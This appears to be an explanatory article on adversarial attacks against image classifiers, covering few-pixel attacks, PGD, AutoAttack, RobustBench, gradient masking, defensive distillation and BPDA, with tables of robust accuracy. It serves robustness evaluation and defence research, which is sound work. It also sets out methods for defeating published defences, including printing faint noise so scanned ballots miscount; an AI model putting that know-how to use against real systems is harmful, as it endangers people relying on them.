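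The small transformers that Hong and colleagues attacked don't settle the question. The one-layer model, for example, treats every pixel as a separate unit, so it has no patches that could dilute a change to one pixel. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) added up the gradients of full-size vision transformers over 1,000 images and found that pixels at the centres of patches affect the output more than those at the edges. They also trained the models on poisoned data to react to a single altered pixel, and could then change the predicted label of every validation image with one pixel. That success rate does not apply to normally trained models.

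The evidence is better for attacks that change more pixels. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, ran an existing black-box attack called BruSLe on ImageNet models, allowing it to change 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels. It succeeded on 98.6% of images for the transformer ViT-Base, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.3% for VGG19. The transformer was no safer at this budget, although attacking it took an average of 1,509 queries, compared with 913 for ResNet-50 and 391 for VGG19.

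### How attacks choose several pixels

Allowing more pixels gives the attacker more power but makes the search harder. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, before choosing their colours. In differential evolution, each candidate for a five-pixel attack consists of 25 numbers, compared with five for a one-pixel attack. *Pixle* (2022) reports that this five-pixel attack succeeded on 64.7% of CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet18 and 84.5% against a VGG11.

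Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduces CornerSearch, which uses the results of changing single pixels to guide which pixels it changes together. It needs only the model's logits.

1. Try eight extreme colours at every pixel, setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 runs on a CIFAR-10 image. If any change alters the label, stop.
2. For each rival class, rank the changes by how far they raise that class's logit relative to the original class's. Make one more ranking for the best rival of any class.
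3. Draw k changes at random from the top 100 of a ranking and apply them together. The change ranked i has probability (201 − 2i)/10,000, so the first is 199 times as likely as the last.
4. Make 1,000 such draws from each ranking. Start with k = 2 and add one pixel at a time, up to 50, until the label changes.

The draws are independent, so the search can't get stuck after a poor early choice. But CornerSearch can miss combinations of pixels that each have little effect alone, and it never tries intermediate colours.

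PGD-ℓ0, from the same paper, uses gradients. It takes a gradient step on the whole image, then keeps the changes to the k pixels that contribute most to the step and restores the rest to their original colours. SparseFool, which shares two authors with DeepFool, minimises the ℓ1 norm to avoid having to choose a set of pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search over sets of pixels and their colours, and reports that this beat every earlier few-pixel attack it tested, including those with access to gradients.

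GreedyPixel visits one pixel at a time, in an order based on the gradients of a substitute model. It tries eight colour changes at each pixel and keeps the best one if it lowers the original class's lead. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with no limit on the size of each colour change, it succeeded on every image after an average of 318 queries. At eight queries per pixel, that is about 40 pixels visited, so it does not necessarily find the smallest set of pixels that would work.

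Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, made the number of changed values itself suitable for gradient methods. An exact count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. They replace it with a smooth approximation and minimise

L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where d is the number of values in the image and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The loss L is the original class's lead over its nearest rival, plus 1, and drops to 0 once the label is wrong. The second term can never exceed 1, so reaching a wrong label takes priority over reducing the count.

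This alone tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold if the image currently fools the model and lowers it otherwise. After 1,000 steps, it returns the image that fooled the model with the fewest changed values. σ-zero also led the ℓ0 results in AttackBench, although Cinà is the first author of both papers.

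### From one pixel to ten

Croce and Hein ran CornerSearch on a Network in Network, one of the architectures in the original one-pixel experiments. It succeeded on 99.56% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, changing a median of two pixels. Su and colleagues' direct one-pixel attack on their own version of this architecture had failed on about 65% of such images. Many images that withstand a one-pixel attack would therefore probably be misclassified if two pixels were changed.

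Attacks that can change up to ten pixels reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at this limit on 500 CIFAR-10 images, for an ordinary model and three models trained on different kinds of adversarial examples.

| Training | SparseFool | PGD-ℓ0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
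| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 60.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ0 | 63.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

Under SparseFool, all four models look similar and fairly robust. CornerSearch lowers the ordinary model's figure by 55 percentage points and shows a large benefit from training on sparse changes. The ℓ0 model was trained on examples generated by PGD-ℓ0, which might inflate its figure in the PGD-ℓ0 column. But CornerSearch was not used in training, and the model still scores 46.0% against it.

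Training against small changes to every pixel value helps much less. Wang and colleagues found the same with newer models. A ten-pixel BruSLe attack succeeded on 98.7% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and on 57% to 76% against three adversarially trained ones.

Cinà and colleagues tested robust models with larger budgets, counted in colour values instead of pixels. Changing 24 values can affect between 8 and 24 pixels. The table shows robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, calculated from their success rates.

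| Model and attack | 24 values | 50 values | 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞: PGD-ℓ0 | 61.8% | 40.3% | 12.8% |
| Trained against ℓ∞: Sparse-RS | 27.5% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Trained against ℓ∞: σ-zero | 22.9% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained against ℓ1: PGD-ℓ0 | 77.0% | 63.8% | 32.5% |
| Trained against ℓ1: Sparse-RS | 69.1% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained against ℓ1: σ-zero | 61.3% | 27.0% | 1.5% |

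The model trained against ℓ1 changes is much more robust when an attack can change 24 values, but changing 100 values, about 3% of the image, defeats both models. At 50 values, testing with PGD-ℓ0 overstates the ℓ1 model's robust accuracy by at least 37 percentage points. On another ℓ1-trained model, a rival attack did slightly better than σ-zero at all three budgets.

The median number of changed values can be a misleading way to compare models, because an image that a model already misclassifies counts as needing no changes. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which can lower a defended model's median. On ImageNet, σ-zero needed a median of five values for an ordinary ResNet-18 and three for one of the adversarially trained models. Yet with up to 24 values, the attack succeeded on 82.6% of images for the ordinary model and 76.9% for the defended one.

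### Proving robustness to a few pixels

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as the number of changed pixels grows, so researchers have built verifiers that rule out whole sets of changes at once. In the basic calculation, for a linear score, the verifier finds the largest drop in the correct class's lead that any colour could cause at each pixel. It then adds up the k largest drops to get the most that changing k pixels could lower the lead. If the four most influential pixels can lower the lead by 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, no two-pixel change can lower it by more than 1.6, so an image with a lead of 1.7 is safe from every two-pixel attack.

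For a neural network, a verifier replaces the score with linear bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound method, which splits an unresolved problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) covers the possible sets of pixels with larger blocks and analyses those, which cut average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives tighter bounds that made the leading verifier about three times as fast on its hardest problems.

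### Few pixels are not the same as an invisible change

A single pixel changed without any limit on its colour often stands out, especially against a plain background. Croce and Hein note that such pixels usually look completely different from those around them. Wang and colleagues asked thirty people to pick out altered images that they could not distinguish from the originals. None of 50 CIFAR-10 images with ten pixels changed by BruSLe passed this test, compared with 32 of 50 when AutoAttack could change every value by up to 4/255.

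Sparse attacks can matter even when the changes are visible. Croce and Hein compare them to failed pixels in a camera, dirt on a windscreen or a sticker on an object, none of which would stop a person from recognising the scene. But an attacker who needs to avoid notice has fewer options. Croce and Hein also tested less noticeable attacks, which adjust a pixel's brightness only where the surrounding colours already vary. With up to 100 pixels, the stronger of these attacks left the ordinary CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 27.6%, compared with 2.2% when ten pixels could take any colour.

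## Which attacks are strong enough to test a defence?

Defence papers usually report robust accuracy at one fixed budget, most often 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, which requires a fixed-budget attack. For several years the usual choice was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues described its successor, AutoAttack, as the de facto standard.

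### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to train networks and to test them. Each step in ℓ∞ is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is normally smaller than the budget ε. The projection Π moves the new point to the nearest allowed point. In ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel value so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.

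Suppose an image has two values, both 0.5, and the model has two classes. If the attacker changes the values by a and b, the correct class's lead over the other class is

lead = 0.9 − 10a − 8b + 100b²

The loss rises as the lead falls, and the label changes when the lead drops below 0. The budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.06.

At the start the lead is 0.9, and raising either value reduces it, so the first step is to (a, b) = (0.06, 0.06). The lead there is 0.18. Raising a would still reduce it, but raising b would now increase it, because the b² term rises faster than the linear term falls. The second step therefore raises a and lowers b, to (0.12, 0). This exceeds the budget, so the projection cuts a back to 0.10. At (0.10, 0) the lead is −0.1, so the attack has succeeded. The fast gradient sign method would have gone straight to (0.10, 0.10), where the lead is still 0.1, and failed.

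### How the settings can weaken PGD

PGD can miss adversarial examples if its step is too large. If the lead in the example began at 1.14 instead of 0.9, PGD would soon reach a = 0.10 and then alternate forever between b = 0, where the lead is 0.14, and b = 0.06, where it is 0.02. There are adversarial examples between those points, and PGD would find one at b = 0.03, where the lead is −0.01, if the step were halved. Steps that are too small can also miss adversarial examples, since twenty steps of ε/100 cover at most a fifth of the budget.

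Running an attack for more steps helps only while the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and those runs gave no better final result. An attack run for 1,000 steps is therefore not necessarily stronger than one run for 50.

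A run can also end at a local maximum, a point where no small change raises the loss although a larger one would. Attackers usually deal with this by restarting from random points within the budget and counting the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

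Madry et al.'s conjecture that PGD is the strongest first-order attack held up fairly well on their own networks. Croce and Hein's later attacks lowered the networks' robust accuracy from the published 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. PGD overestimated the robustness of many other defences by much more.

### Do PGD's steps reveal how robust a model is?

Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) examined what happens during a PGD run as well as at the end. The experiment used one small network design and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of clothing. PGD ran for 20 steps of ε/4, with three restarts for measuring robust accuracy.

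| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained models, ending at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. Durgule contrasts this with their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, and concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracies are only about two percentage points apart, so one would expect similar curves. Durgule also recorded runs at 0.2, where the models do differ, but the paper shows only those at 0.1.

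Durgule finds that the number of steps before the label changes distinguishes the models better. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, while the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly even after all 20. Judged by accuracy, the two defended models still seem to differ only modestly at this budget, where they correctly classify about 85% and 89% of the images they got right before the attack.

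The paper also takes the loss levelling off as a sign that 20 steps were enough. Croce and Hein saw the loss level off in the same way in runs that had stalled at a poor solution, so 68.24% may be well above the true figure. Durgule suggests AutoAttack as a follow-up.

### Automatic step sizes

The first part of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), which leaves the user only the number of steps to choose. It starts with a very large step, 2ε, and reduces it when progress slows. With 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size in either of two cases:

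- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss
- the best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size was not halved there.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. This would end the alternation between b = 0 and b = 0.06 in the example with a lead of 1.14. APGD also uses momentum, so each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

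Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, covering three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Using the standard cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 of the models. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single version of PGD. APGD's practical advantage is that it adjusts the step size automatically. The best step size for PGD varies from model to model, and an evaluator who picks the wrong one makes the defence look better than it is.

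### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Changing the loss made a larger difference. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is very close to 0, and a computer may round it to exactly 0. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is then also 0, so the image doesn't change.

A model can reach this state without being any more robust. In the earlier example, the logits were 4, 2 and 1, and the first class was correct. Multiplying all three by 100 changes no decision, but softmax now gives the second class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the usual 32-bit numbers. The computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient becomes zero, which is one form of gradient masking.

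Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. APGD with cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 40.22%.

Their replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, where the correct class has the largest, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −2/3. Logits of 400, 200 and 100 give the same loss, −200/300, because scaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, since the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The loss is positive only when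 the predicted label is wrong.

A targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the target's logit z_t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change as well. With the old one, a target class ranked third would give a loss of exactly −1 however close its score came to the correct class's, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered average robust accuracy across the same 43 models from 54.00% to 48.53%. Targeting particular labels often lowered robust accuracy further. On one CIFAR-10 model, it was 49.40% under the untargeted attack and 37.54% under the targeted one.

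### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), the relative of DeepFool described earlier, against the same number of labels.
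4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

On CIFAR-10 the nine targets are all the wrong labels. On ImageNet they are nine of 999.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random-search attack that uses only the model's scores. It never computes a gradient, so a defence that makes gradients useless does not stop it. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by ε. It then picks a square at random, raises or lowers each colour channel within it by ε, and runs the model. If the correct class's lead has fallen, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. With AutoAttack's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image start at 29 × 29 pixels and shrink to 4 × 4.

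*Less Is More*, a 2025 paper by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured how much each attack in AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of images for which AutoAttack had found an ℓ∞ adversarial example by the end of each stage, for a typical adversarially trained network and for one that obscures its gradients.

| Attacks run | Adversarially trained | Obscured gradients | Model passes per image (first network) |
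|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

On the first network, the last two attacks found nothing new and took nearly four-fifths of the computation. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't worthwhile for standard robust models. But someone testing a new defence doesn't know in advance whether the defence is a standard robust model. Without Square Attack, the second network's robustness would have looked 11 points higher.

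### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, without adjusting it for any particular defence, on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

The one exception was a model whose developers had reported 52.81% robust accuracy, against AutoAttack's 52.84%. They had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. A well-tuned older attack could therefore give an accurate result, but few published evaluations were this thorough.

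The table shows the robust accuracy of five of the models. The first four are CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255, and the last is an MNIST model at 0.3.

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
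| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| A new training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Kernelised manifold mapping | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each attack does badly against at least one defence. APGD with cross-entropy barely affects the model with the new training loss, but targeted APGD fools that model on every image. FAB finds no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, a network with a discontinuous output, and Square Attack does best there. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, coming within 12 points of the best single attack on every model.

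The errors also changed the ranking. Adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robustness of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that the paper compared at 8/255. It ranked 17th under AutoAttack, below plain adversarial training, whose published figure was over 20 points lower.

Small differences in this comparison could be due to chance. Some papers reported results on only part of the test set, and on 1,000 images chance can shift a robust accuracy near 50% by about three points. But chance would not push 48 of 49 results in the same direction. The sample was also not random, because several researchers did not reply or could not supply their models. Croce and Hein helped develop all four attacks, but that matters little here because anyone can check an adversarial example.

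They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench's rules

AutoAttack made a standard leaderboard possible. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes the maximum perturbation at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers temporarily accept entries without the model, but mark the results as unverified.

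The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels. Gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and the attacks that remain are usually weaker.
- Models that behave randomly. The same image can receive different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the gradients are noisy.
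- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Backpropagating through that process is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They acknowledge an exception for defences with provable guarantees in the project's documentation. The rules make the scores more trustworthy, but they exclude some defences that may work.

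AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules, so the software also prints a warning. Square Attack uses less information about the model than the other three attacks do, so it should rarely find anything they missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below their result, the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable. The idea for this check came from the k-Winners-Take-All defence, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points below the others' result. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered the model's robust accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

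The organisers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list both AutoAttack's result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The web page *Initial Query* contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from about 2024, in which only two of the 95 entries carry the flag, though about a third are marked "Unknown". One of the two is k-Winners-Take-All, and the other is Stable Neural ODE, which adds a new component to an existing network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, about 5 points higher than that of the network it was built on. When the evaluators also tried adversarial examples made for that original network, the figure fell to 64.20%, about 2 points below the original network's.

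### Defences that a fixed attack misses

AutoAttack is useful as a standard because it is the same for every model, but this also means that a defence can defeat it by breaking one of its assumptions. Designers may do this unintentionally by keeping the ideas that score well, since some score well because the attack fails. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences and found that no single attack strategy would have worked against all of them.

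Defences with dummy classes are a recent example. A ten-class model of this kind has twenty outputs, because each real class has a dummy partner. Training steers adversarial examples of cats toward "dummy cat", which the model then reports as "cat". Suppose an attack produces logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". "Cat" is no longer the highest output, which is what AutoAttack's losses are designed to achieve, but the final label is still "cat". To succeed, the attack has to push both cat outputs below "dog".

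Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that does this by lowering both outputs at once, with more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. As they describe it, the defended model breaks none of RobustBench's three rules. The warning flag might not help either, since Square Attack is also designed to lower the correct class's output relative to the others.

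Some designers now anticipate the problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) proposes a defence that compares an image's features with typical features for each class, and adjusts those in abrupt jumps. Wang warns that standard gradient attacks alone would give a false sense of security, so he or she adds attacks on several substitute models, including the network's original classifier. This kind of test exposed Stable Neural ODE. It is more convincing than AutoAttack alone, but Wang also chose the substitutes, so an outsider might still find better ones.

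Some random defences require changes to the attack. Croce and Hein tested six models with a random component. In three, the randomness had little influence, so they tested each at two budgets with the ordinary attacks. For the other three, they averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step so that the random variation partly cancelled out. They also adapted Square Attack to judge each change by its average effect over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that a little randomness can make the attack fail. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. One model's robust accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

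Many purifying defences are random too. They try to remove the perturbation before classification, for instance with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, point out that by default AutoAttack runs the model only once to decide whether an altered image is adversarial. Suppose the first attack produces an image that fools the model on one run in five. If it happens to fool the model during that check, AutoAttack records a success and the later attacks skip the image, even if they could have found a version that works nine times out of ten. When the evaluator runs the model again on the saved image, the model will probably give the right label, so the evaluation counts the image as correctly classified even though a better attack would usually have fooled the model.

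## How can a failed attack be mistaken for a robust model?

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no adversarial example lies within the perturbation budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead to the ones that exist. Researchers call the second problem gradient masking. Robust accuracy measured with PGD or a similar attack can then be close to 100% when the true figure is 0%.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced gradient masking in published defences to calculations that destroy the gradient, randomness, and very long chains of computation. Networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training, without any special component.

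### Saturated outputs

Very large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as they did in the CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Suppose a two-class model gives an image logits of 120 and 0, with the correct class first. The wrong class's probability is about 10⁻⁵², well below the smallest positive 32-bit number (about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵), so the computer stores 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones:

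∂J/∂z = (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

Backpropagation multiplies this result by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so every entry of the image's gradient is also 0.

A model's label may be easy to flip even when an attack fails. Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 1.2 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one, and its designer makes a second network by multiplying every logit by 100. A perturbation that lowers the correct class's lead by 1.5 in the first network lowers it by 150 in the second, from 120 to −30, so it fools both. But PGD gets a usable gradient only from the first network, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.23.

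### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a general defence. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits before the exponential:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, but 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 at T = 10. The designer trains one network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for the training images. The designer then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities instead of the usual labels, and sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

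Papernot and colleagues argued that defensive distillation smooths the model, so that its output changes less around each image. They reported that it shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. It cut the success rate of a targeted attack that changes a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

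That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the attacks failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits in their experiment added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. Setting the temperature T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits, which saturate the softmax. The tiny gradients were therefore a numerical effect and didn't show that the decision boundary had moved farther from the inputs.

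Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing gradients, and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, but they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner tested distillation with their minimum-norm attack, which works directly on the logits. It succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. In the original experiments on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had reduced the older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. But the average ℓ2 distance that the new attack found, also on MNIST, had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

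They concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, the average ℓ2 distance for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. That may be a small real gain, or the attack may have missed nearer examples. They also could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks after they divided the logits by T.

### The same fault in networks with no defence

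*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found saturation in ordinary networks. The researchers trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot, and considered an attacker who prints ballots with faint noise so that an empty bubble counts as a vote. The classifiers were common designs, not those of any actual voting machine.

Some of the networks became extremely confident because filled and empty bubbles are so easy to tell apart. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images.

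Mahmood and colleagues worked through one image by hand. Its logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which should give the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned 0. The 32-bit format can represent that number at reduced precision, so the hardware or software presumably replaced it with 0. A similar-looking image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero.

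To fix the attack, they replaced cross-entropy with the numerator of AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss. They left out the denominator because it needs a third logit, which a two-class model doesn't have. The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and its gradient does not fade as the gap grows. The table shows the share of 1,000 correctly classified images that survived APGD with each loss, at five ℓ∞ budgets. Some networks were also trained on ambiguous marks.

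| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks: cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks: logit gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks: cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks: logit gap | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only: cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
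| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only: logit gap | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The first network failed completely at a budget too small for people to notice, but the attack using cross-entropy didn't reveal this. The last network also had masked gradients, yet the better loss made almost no difference at budgets up to 16/255. Masking is therefore a reason to distrust a robustness figure, but it doesn't prove that the model is weak at a given budget.

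A modest error would matter in this application. In one example from the paper, a perturbation that works on one ballot in ten reverses the result of a race with a two-point margin, assuming that 12% of voters left the race blank and some did not correct spoiled ballots. However, printing and scanning destroyed the faint perturbations for several of the networks.

Besides changing the loss, an attacker can use a scaling factor to reduce rounding error. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives one that minimises this error, and reports stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.

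### Steps with no useful derivative

Some defences pass the image through a function whose output changes in jumps, such as rounding or JPEG compression. A small change to the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which store numbers in few bits to run on small devices.

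Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forward, with the awkward step in place, but uses a smooth stand-in for that step when backpropagating. If the step g returns roughly the image it received, the stand-in can be the identity function, which changes nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For example, suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the correct class's lead is 5u − 2.6, where u is one rounded value. The pixel starts at 0.60, where the lead is 0.4. Values slightly above or below 0.60 also round to 0.6, so the true derivative is 0. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gets a derivative of 5, so the attack lowers the pixel. In steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.58 and 0.56, which still round to 0.6, and then to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5. The lead is then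 −0.1, and the label changes.

The gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the stand-in on the forward pass, which means attacking a different model from the real one. This was much less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

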